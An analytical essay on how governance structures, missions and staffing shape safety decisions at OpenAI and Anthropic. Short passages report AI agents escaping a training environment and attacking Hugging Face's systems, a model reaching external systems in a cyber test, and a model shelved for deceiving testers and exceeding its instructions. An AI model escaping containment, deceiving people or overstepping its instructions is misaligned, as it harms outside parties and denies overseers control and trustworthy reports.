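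More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees responded by signing a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board despite its large investment, but it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers OpenAI depended on. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to come. The directors could keep legal control of OpenAI, but most of its staff might then soon be doing the same work at Microsoft. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

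Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees also admired Altman, they had heard no convincing case against him, and Microsoft's offer made it fairly safe to sign. Nobody can tell from the signatures how much each reason counted, and employees might have signed the same letter even if they had no shares to sell.

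The independent review that OpenAI commissioned found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the evidence is poor for accounts that treat the episode as a defeat of safety by profit. The episode is much better evidence that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can't make the decision last if employees and a major supplier are able to rebuild the company elsewhere.

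### The 2025 settlement and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit's charitable assets. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the new structure protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants.

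Under the settlement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Within a year, the foundation also had to add a director with no seat on the company's board.

If the dispute over the hacking model arose at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the risks and recommend safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, would then decide whether the model was safe enough to release. The outsiders on the Safety and Security Committee could still halt an approved release, an explicit power that Anthropic's trustees lack. Microsoft and the other investors could not vote to reverse the committee's decision, because they do not elect the directors.

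The weakness of this power is that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. If Altman and the company's board resisted the committee, Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of the nine to vote for their own dismissal.

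The foundation also owns 26% of the company, so a $100 billion increase in OpenAI's value makes the foundation $26 billion richer. It can spend that money on good causes, so even a director who cares only about the charity has a financial reason to want the company to grow. Aprill thinks that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy website that grades OpenAI's first year under the settlement, concludes that the foundation met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its factual complaint about the boards is correct, although by the website's own account, OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline and so complied.

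A less familiar complaint concerns directors' outside investments. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. Under the settlement, directors must ignore the interests of OpenAI's stockholders when deciding questions of safety, but a director might also gain personally if OpenAI buys more chips or electricity. None of this establishes that OpenAI made a bad deal or that any director let a personal stake affect a safety decision, so the campaigners overstate the case when they write that a year of OpenAI's behaviour has "proven the point" about profit and mission.

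They also cite an incident in summer 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because the agents were still in training. The committee's power to require better procedures might have helped, but only if its members had known which procedures were weak. In November 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain had questioned whether a handful of part-time directors could oversee this work.

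### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit could have led to a court ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 and left its board three years later. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

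To succeed, Musk had to show that his early exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a formal charitable trust, and that they had violated it when they restructured OpenAI. The court decided neither question because on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

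OpenAI won the case, but that does not mean that the court approved its restructuring. The outcome also shows why it is difficult to use private lawsuits against mission drift, the gradual movement of an organisation's conduct away from its mission. Musk had three years to sue, but OpenAI changed over a longer period. It created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took Microsoft's money in stages and completed its restructuring in 2025. A donor may have too little to complain about at the first step, yet miss the deadline by waiting until the change is unmistakable. Attorneys general are better placed because they can negotiate terms before a restructuring takes place, and California gives its own attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

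### Does money always win?

In a 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave one explanation of how companies can lose their missions even when their shareholders aren't greedy. They called this process "amoral drift".

Suppose an investor owns 100 shares in a company that avoids polluting, and a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting offers $10 a share above the market price. Selling would earn her an extra $1,000. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone. But her shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the bid, so she values her responsibility for the outcome at half a cent. She sells, as do thousands of others who reason the same way. Directors who foresee this start polluting first to keep control. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart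 and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

Hart and Zingales suggested that founders protect a clean company through its charter, shares with unequal votes, or an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic has some version of each. A bidder could not win control of Anthropic even by buying every Class A share, so the takeover process Hart and Zingales described should not work there while the founders' share and the trust remain in place. At OpenAI, the foundation's power to appoint directors has a similar effect.

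*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that both companies will probably drift anyway. They took power from shareholders but not from "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others who do more than invest and have a large stake in future profits. AI companies are especially exposed because they need scarce researchers and enormous computing power. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 support this account over the original one, since no bidder appeared and no shareholder voted. They are weaker evidence for the prediction about profit, because the directors had not been trying to make OpenAI less profitable.

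Anthropic has similar dependencies. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%, all without general votes, and both supply it with computing power. Zinner reports that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, but notes that their existence is not evidence that anyone has used them to apply pressure. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all on computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. A company with such large bills may be unable to afford a long delay easily, even if nobody threatens it.

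Lévesque makes the broadest claim, that financial interests prevail under every structure. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she attributes this to the rising cost of training and running AI systems, which keeps companies dependent on investors. Google's refusal to give DeepMind independence and OpenAI's removal of its profit cap are consistent with her claim. xAI's loss of its public benefit status supports it less clearly, because Musk controlled the company and might have had reasons other than money.

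The claim is too strong if taken literally. Anthropic's refusal to allow the US military unrestricted use of its models is an apparent exception, although a reputation for principle can also be worth money. OpenAI's 2025 settlement is a partial exception. The company's investors would presumably have preferred a nonprofit that only gave out grants, but they had to accept one that appoints every director and can halt a release. Financial interests shaped the settlement but did not determine all of it, because two public officials with legal authority over the nonprofit's assets resisted.

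Both companies can defend their structures while admitting that they care about money. If influence over safety depends on having the most capable models, as both have argued, they need money from ordinary investors, who invest only if they expect a return. Anthropic says it designed its trust to make trustees independent enough to balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. It could add that a trust that has never forced a confrontation may be working well, because managers who expect objections have a reason to drop bad plans early.

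That last argument is plausible but hard to check, because a trust that quietly prevents dangerous releases would look the same from outside as one that never influences anything. Aprill makes a related complaint about OpenAI, that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little. Anthropic must now publish more about its finances and directors because it has public shareholders, but it does not have to disclose when a trustee objected to a release or what happened next.

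## How a mission affects who joins, who stays and how hard they work

OpenAI's employees helped reverse their board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Researchers and engineers at every frontier AI company also test the models and decide whether to mention an odd result. A mission may change who applies for those jobs, how much pay they ask for and who leaves first.

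### Why a believer works harder for a smaller bonus

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, the economists Besley and Ghatak (2004) modelled an employer who needs a worker to carry out a project. The employer can see whether the project succeeds but not how hard the worker tried, so it can tie a bonus only to success. Success is worth π to the employer. The worker receives a fixed wage, plus a bonus b if the project succeeds. A worker who believes in the mission also values success for its own sake, by an amount θ, which is zero for a worker who cares only about money.

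The worker chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability of success. Effort has a cost of e²/2, so each extra bit is harder to supply than the last. Success brings the worker b + θ in total, so the worker's best choice is e = b + θ. The employer foresees this and picks the bonus b that maximises its own expected gain, (π − b)(b + θ). A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of the proceeds. The employer's best choice is b = (π − θ)/2, which makes effort e = (π + θ)/2. When θ rises by a dollar, the bonus falls by 50 cents and effort rises by the equivalent of 50 cents.

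These formulas hold if the employer values success more than the worker does, π + θ is less than 1, and the worker has no attractive offer elsewhere. If another employer is bidding for the worker, the bonus has to match what the worker could get there. The table gives an example of each case, with one unit in the model equal to $100,000 and success worth $60,000 to the employer. The rival's offer is worth $12,500 to the worker beyond the fixed wage, after allowing for effort.

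| | Worker who cares only about money | Worker who also values success at $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No good offer elsewhere** | | |
| Bonus for success | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 40% |
| Employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage | $9,000 | $16,000 |
| **A rival is bidding** | | |
| Bonus for success | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 50% |
| Employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage | $5,000 | $15,000 |

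In the model, a worker who believes in the mission works harder than one who doesn't, and for a smaller bonus, when no rival employer is bidding for them. If a rival does bid, the believer accepts $20,000 less than the other worker but works no harder, because the outside offer determines how much effort the employer has to pay for. The model therefore implies that in a bidding war like the one for AI researchers in 2025, a mission will mainly save the company money.

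That saving depends on the rival not offering a similar mission. Besley and Ghatak assume that workers value success most at an employer whose mission matches their own views, so workers tend to end up at employers who share those views. A researcher who thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions are equally good has no reason to accept less pay from either.

Workers need some assurance that the employer will not change the mission after they join. Besley and Ghatak suggest that nonprofit status or a board of trustees can provide it. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation may therefore help with recruitment even if they never overrule a manager.

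The model fits some evidence from American hospitals. Besley and Ghatak cite research finding that managers' performance bonuses are larger relative to salary at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones. As competition in health care increased, nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to results, as the model predicts when outside offers improve.

The model's main limitation for questions of risk is that it allows projects to fail but not to harm anyone. It predicts that believers will work harder, but not that they will be more careful. A worker who thinks of success as a safe release will put extra effort into testing, while one who thinks of it as reaching AGI soon will put the effort into getting there.

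### Do people accept less pay for a good cause?

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano of Columbia Business School tested whether workers ask for less money from an employer with good intentions. Burbano ran two experiments on websites where people look for short jobs. The workers did not know they were taking part in research.

In the first experiment, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small tasks, and offered a one-minute job interpreting images. Some workers, chosen at random, first read about the company's gifts to charity. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents. Burbano drew a wage at random and gave the job only to people whose minimum was no higher, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Among 434 workers, those who had read about the gifts asked for an average of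 14.0 cents, compared with 15.8 cents for the others.

That difference could plausibly be due to chance. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about seven cents more than other workers, and the message removed about six cents of that premium. If the same is true of AI researchers, a mission could save a company the most money on the people it most wants to hire.

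The second experiment involved a real start-up hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for freelancers. Applicants who read that the company wanted to have "a positive impact on the broader community" bid $73.10 on average, and the others bid $130.59. A few extreme bids account for part of this gap, which shrank to about $30 when Burbano excluded them and adjusted for applicants' characteristics. Only 79 people applied, and the message about community also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may itself have affected bids.

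The workers who responded did not necessarily care about the cause. In a survey after the first experiment, workers who took the charity message as a sign that the company would treat its own workers well had asked for noticeably less money, and an entirely selfish person could reason the same way. Later experiments in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found something closer to Besley and Ghatak's θ. A message about an employer's charitable giving made workers more willing to do extra work, and those who cared most about helping others responded most.

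The start-up on Elance told applicants about its goals but gave them no way to check whether it was sincere. The statement cost nothing to make but still lowered the price of labour, so any company, sincere or not, has a reason to publish an attractive mission. This probably works less well on people who stay for years, since they have time to find out whether the company means it.

Burbano's workers had already applied when they read the messages, so her experiments did not test whether a mission changes who applies. Studying zookeepers provides some evidence on people who chose their work for its purpose, because the job pays little and offers few promotions. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The Call of the Wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who felt called to the work found more meaning in it and identified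 more strongly with their occupation. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard.

In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson suggested that managers might pay zookeepers with a calling less because they know these keepers won't quit. The lower pay could also arise because keepers with a calling choose jobs that pay badly, or because badly paid keepers without one leave the profession. According to Entrepreneur's *Staffers Might Love Their Jobs... And Never Tell You*, many keepers loved their work but pretended to their managers that they hated it, so that nobody could take advantage of their devotion.

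### Goals that staff can act on

A workforce's sense of purpose does not reliably improve a company's results. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) analysed surveys of 456,666 employees at 429 listed American companies over six years. It measured purpose by how far employees agreed with statements such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job". On its own, this measure had no clear relationship with profitability or stock market value.

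Gartenberg and colleagues then found two types of company with a strong sense of purpose. In one type, employees also reported a family feeling and fun at work, and these companies did no better financially than others. In the other, employees also said that management had a clear view of where the company was going and made its expectations clear. Moving from the bottom tenth of companies to the top tenth on this combination of purpose and clarity was associated with a 3.8% increase in return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns).

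Profitable companies may find it easier to give people a sense of purpose and direction. In the full sample, the link between that sense and return on assets disappeared once Gartenberg and colleagues accounted for the previous year's return. The link held among middle managers and salaried professionals, but not among executives, sales staff or hourly workers. If success caused the sense of purpose, the link should have been strongest among executives and sales staff, whose pay depends most on results. This makes it more plausible that purpose improves returns, but doesn't prove it. Researchers and engineers at AI companies belong to these middle ranks, although the study measured financial performance, not safety.

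NASA is a well-known example of an organisation whose distant ideal motivated people. In *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon* (2018), Wharton management scholar Andrew Carton used speeches, memos and interviews to study how NASA's leaders talked about its goals in the 1960s. The janitor's remark in the title is apocryphal, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, but Carton found similar comments from real employees.

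He started from a paradox. A goal such as advancing science is inspiring because it is vast and has no end date, but for the same reasons an engineer wiring a circuit can't easily see what the circuit has to do with it. Before 1961, NASA's staff talked mostly about the technical details of upcoming flights. Carton argues that President John F. Kennedy connected the two in four steps:

1. He reduced NASA's three broad aims to one, advancing science by exploring the solar system.
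2. He turned attention to a single event with a deadline, a moon landing before the end of the decade.
3. He set out three programmes leading to it: Mercury would put a person into orbit, Gemini would practise docking in space, and Apollo would develop everything else that a landing required.
4. He tied the landing back to the ideal, telling an audience in Houston that "new hopes for knowledge and peace" were on the moon.

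With only three programmes to remember, employees could see how their daily work contributed to reaching the moon. Neil Armstrong recalled that when people concentrated on "thousands of little incremental steps", they did not think much about the final goal. Once Apollo was under way and no further programmes remained to aim for, the mission planner Owen Maynard wrote six new milestones on blackboards around the Houston headquarters.

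Carton's evidence comes from one organisation that achieved its goal. People who hated working there are harder to find in the archives, many of the recollections date from after the landing, and the Cold War gave the work an urgency that few employers can match. Carton can explain how staff came to see their work as putting a man on the moon, but he doesn't compare them with staff at a similar agency whose leaders left out the four steps.

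AI companies could easily copy most of this method, since they already have a distant ideal and each new model is a milestone. But Kennedy's goal of "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to the earth" included a clear test of safety, because NASA would have missed it if the crew had died on the way home. Staff at an AI company can use benchmark scores and release dates to judge how close they are to more capable systems, but no single event would show that they had developed those systems safely. Staff who follow the visible milestones may come to think of capability as the mission.

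### Who keeps the researchers

Anthropic, which emphasises safety more than most of its rivals, compares well on hiring and departures. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, measured how many recent recruits stayed with each company. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that Anthropic's figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023 and counts those still there two years later. In August, Fortune (2026) published data from the research firm Zeki on how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left.

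| Company | Recruits who stayed two years (SignalFire) | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Zeki's ratio of hires to departures depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. A start-up with 100 researchers that loses five and hires 110 has a ratio of 22. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that loses 50 and hires 100 has a ratio of two. Both lose 5% of their researchers, so the difference in their ratios is due to hiring, not loyalty. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, and slower hiring could account for some of the fall.

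SignalFire's retention figures are better evidence of loyalty, but the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is only two percentage points, even though DeepMind has no trust comparable to Anthropic's. Contracts may also have kept some people from moving. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were using strict non-compete clauses and very high pay to keep their best researchers.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. It attributed some of this to Anthropic being "the hot new startup" and to DeepMind having a larger team of long-serving staff for others to recruit from. In Zeki's data for the year to August 2026, 25% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Few people would choose Meta because they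 wanted a more cautious employer, so at least some of those who left DeepMind probably had other reasons.

The contest over pay in summer 2025 is more revealing. Meta was hiring for its new superintelligence group, and Mark Zuckerberg often approached researchers at rival companies himself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. According to OODA Loop, he added that employees were staying anyway. His claim that they were staying is also a recruiting message, but it is consistent with SignalFire's figures and with what Besley and Ghatak's model predicts for a company whose staff believe in its mission.

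It is hard to tell how much of this loyalty is due to the mission. A hypothetical researcher might earn $2 million a year at Anthropic and turn down $5 million from Meta. She gives up $3 million a year in pay, but only $500,000 overall if she expects her Anthropic shares to gain $2.5 million a year and would lose them by leaving. She may accept part of that loss in order to work with colleagues she admires on one of the world's best models. Only the rest is evidence of her belief in the mission, and it could be a lot or nothing.

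Prestige and resources also seem to affect who joins and who stays. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. By January 2026 it was losing researchers, at least one of them to OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) interpreted as a sign that new laboratories struggle to compete with established ones.

Asking people about their motives helps only a little, because new recruits have good reason to praise the mission of the company that just hired them, and people who leave for more money seldom say so. Anthropic's share offering may provide a better test. Once employees can sell their shares, many will be rich enough to work anywhere or not at all, so it will be easier to see who stays for the work.

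### Guardians of the mission, or believers in the company

Employees who care about a mission can make a company safer. The zookeepers who felt a calling were willing to criticise their employers, and Thompson said they could become "a thorn in management's side" because they responded to decisions they disliked with moral outrage. An engineer with the same attitude might refuse to sign off a rushed test. She might also do careful work that earns no bonus, such as investigating a strange result nobody else has noticed.

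But recruitment by mission also selects for agreement. People who think that nobody should build AGI are unlikely to apply to a company that exists to build it. Those who do apply may argue about how long to test a model, but rarely about whether to train it. Besley and Ghatak warn that matching workers to missions makes an organisation conservative and harder to change. This could protect a safety mission from a new chief executive who wants to weaken it, but it could also protect a shared mistaken belief, such as too much confidence in a particular testing method.

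Devotion may also make it harder to object. A researcher who sees her job as her life's work loses more than a salary if she is dismissed, so she might keep quiet about a problem that a less committed colleague would report. The zookeepers are also evidence for the opposite tendency, since those with a calling held their zoos to higher standards. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on what people are attached to. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's safety can conclude that the company has become a threat to it, but this is much harder for someone who believes that humanity's safety depends on the company's success.

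### When the worried leave first

A company's attitude to risk can change even if no employee changes their mind. Imagine ten researchers who each estimate the chance that the next model will cause serious harm. Their estimates are 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%, which average 10%. The two most worried researchers cannot persuade their managers to wait, so they resign, as some safety researchers at OpenAI have done. The average among the remaining eight is 3.75%.

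If everyone who puts the danger at 10% or more objects to the release, there were three objectors before the resignations and there is now one. A manager who would have delayed the model if three researchers objected might well overrule a single objector. Recruitment can make the change permanent, because applicants who have read about the resignations and still want to join are probably less worried than average. If the company hires two people whose estimates are 3%, it has ten researchers again, and their average estimate is 3.6%.

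The researchers who left may have been wrong about the risk. If it is actually 2%, the estimates of those who stayed are closer on average. But the company has still lost the people most likely to look for faults, so it will have more difficulty finding out whether they were right. Managers may not notice this because meetings become more harmonious and staff surveys show more confidence in safety.

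Departures can also have the opposite effect. If the two least worried researchers had left for better pay at Meta, the average would have risen from 10% to 12.25%. Readers can therefore infer little about caution from a high turnover rate without knowing who is leaving. Neither SignalFire nor Zeki recorded what leavers thought about risk, and nobody knows how large the effect has been at any real company.

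If the two worried researchers leave for a second company where ten people have an average estimate of 15%, the average there rises to 18.3%. In Besley and Ghatak's model this sorting is efficient, because people work harder alongside others who share their aims. It could also improve safety if worried researchers achieve more together than they did as a minority elsewhere. But if the greatest danger comes from whichever company is least careful, the same moves make the world less safe, because the most worried people leave the company where they are most needed.

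## Where missions did and did not change priorities

Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024. He said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products", and he joined Anthropic later that month.

His complaint suggests judging a mission by how the company divides scarce resources. Every frontier AI company is short of chips, good researchers and time before a rival's next release, so whatever it gives to safety must come from other work. An outsider can learn most from a decision about these resources when they know what the company had promised, what pressure it was under, what it did, and what else might explain its choice.

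### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

OpenAI's own products put pressure on the Superalignment team's share of computing power. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users by November 2023, and every answer used chips that researchers also wanted. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. When Sutskever and Leike left that month, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research groups.

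The promise was also vague. According to Fortune, the team never got a clear answer about whether it would have the full 20% throughout the four years or only a small part of it each year. Under either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while devoting a shrinking share of its computing power to the problem. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team would have had 20 units at any time under the first reading and an average of five under the second. If OpenAI's total then grew to 300 units, those amounts would be less than 7% and less than 2% of it.

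Demand for ChatGPT may not be the whole explanation. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and reportedly took little part in the company's work afterwards, so the team lost its most senior advocate a few months after it started. Managers may have thought other research was a better use of the chips. In either case, the mission did not protect the team's share of the chips once the people who cared most about it had lost influence.

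### Reorganising the safety teams

In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team, led by the researcher Joshua Achiam, to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", and the other members, about half a dozen people, moved to other teams. OpenAI described the change as routine.

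The team had no power over releases, so its closure is weak evidence about how much risk OpenAI will accept. It is slightly better evidence about how much OpenAI valued the work, because a shortage of money or staff is not a convincing reason for the closure. OpenAI has thousands of employees and would save almost nothing by reassigning a handful of them.

The Preparedness team had the more important job of assessing whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president in July 2026, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness in the same month, as part of what *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*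 (Dent, 2026) describes as a restructuring. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

A good argument for the merger is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems months before launch, when they are easier to fix. The drawback is that one executive now answers for both groups. If testers ask for eight more weeks to check a hacking model's safeguards, the same vice-president has to worry about both the delay to research and the danger. The number of people and chips OpenAI assigned to catastrophic risks before and after July matters more than whether the Preparedness team still has its name.

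### A shelved model and a postponed share sale

The day after these reports, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. One of its unreleased models had reached external systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also tightening the models' network access and permissions and rewriting its safety rules.

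OpenAI had strong reasons to secure its systems whatever its mission was, since its agents had attacked another company. But it could have tried to improve security while training continued. Pausing its largest training run used up time, which is scarce for a company in a race, and nobody outside the company could have seen the run and demanded a pause.

Six weeks later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models soon afterwards. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better at working without human help.

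*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception in tests and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar". These faults are worse in a model built to work alone, because nobody is watching each step.

They are also commercial faults. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts does not want one that lies about what it has done, so OpenAI might have withheld the model even if it cared only about revenue. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* also describes a broader push in the industry to slow down, and OpenAI could expect harsh criticism if it released a deceptive model two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor,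 GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. But OpenAI's managers could not be sure of that in September, and they did give up a finished product.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide. Shelving a release does not stop a company from using the model internally. Jain acknowledged this when she said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for customers.

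OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is weaker evidence. Altman said in September that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". A listing exposes managers to shareholders who watch quarterly results, and OpenAI would find it easier to pause training without them. But Curry (2026) points out in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that staying private also spares the company from publishing its finances. Altman added that "we don't feel pressure on that". If so, OpenAI gave up little by waiting. Anthropic, whose mission is very similar, went public two months later.

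### What Anthropic removed from its scaling policy

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a set of published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough for them.

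Anthropic removed that promise in version 3, which it published on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts many of the stricter safeguards in the second group. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it both considers itself the leader in the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. A company just behind a reckless rival would not meet the first condition.

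Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report explaining what dangers its models pose and how its safeguards address them. Some of these reports must go to outside reviewers. The nonprofit evaluator METR questioned the method of one report but agreed that the risk was low (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic went beyond these duties in September 2026, when it promised outside evaluators permanent access, and it is giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

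Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
- Governments had not followed with binding rules, as it had hoped in 2023.
- One company could not provide some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as protection against theft by the most capable states.
- If careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

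The reason about testing is the least persuasive. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a good reason to write clearer thresholds, but it is also when a promise to wait would protect people most. The reason about security is better, since a company bound by a rule that no company can satisfy will eventually have to close or break the rule. The argument about competitors is a form of Anthropic's case for a race to the top, its strategy of leading commercially to raise safety standards across the industry.

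In 2023 the promise looked like good evidence that Anthropic cared about safety, because a company that did not care would have been unwilling to risk having to stop. It was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy itself and risked at most criticism for changing its mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Version 3 of the policy requires less of Anthropic and leaves more to its willingness.

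### The Pentagon's terms

In the same week, Anthropic kept a different promise at much greater expense. It had a contract with the US military worth up to $200 million, and its usage policy ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 26 February Amodei refused, although officials had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

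The Pentagon applied the label the next day. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion a year. The label was far more dangerous, because military suppliers might have to stop using Claude to keep their own contracts. Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue.

The government imposed the label under two separate laws, and the courts have since ruled differently on the two versions. A federal judge in California blocked one version in March 2026, and Dubach counts that injunction as evidence that Anthropic's safety mission constrains it. In August the California court found that version to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal appeals court upheld the other version on 25 September by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence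 its own models was a security risk. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The refusal may have helped Anthropic's business, because Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days. Anthropic might also have lost some of the staff it had recruited with its mission if it had given way. But nobody at Anthropic could have been confident that new customers would make up for a dispute with the American government, and the company kept to its position as the consequences grew more serious. Self-interest therefore explains the refusal less well than it explains most decisions by AI companies.

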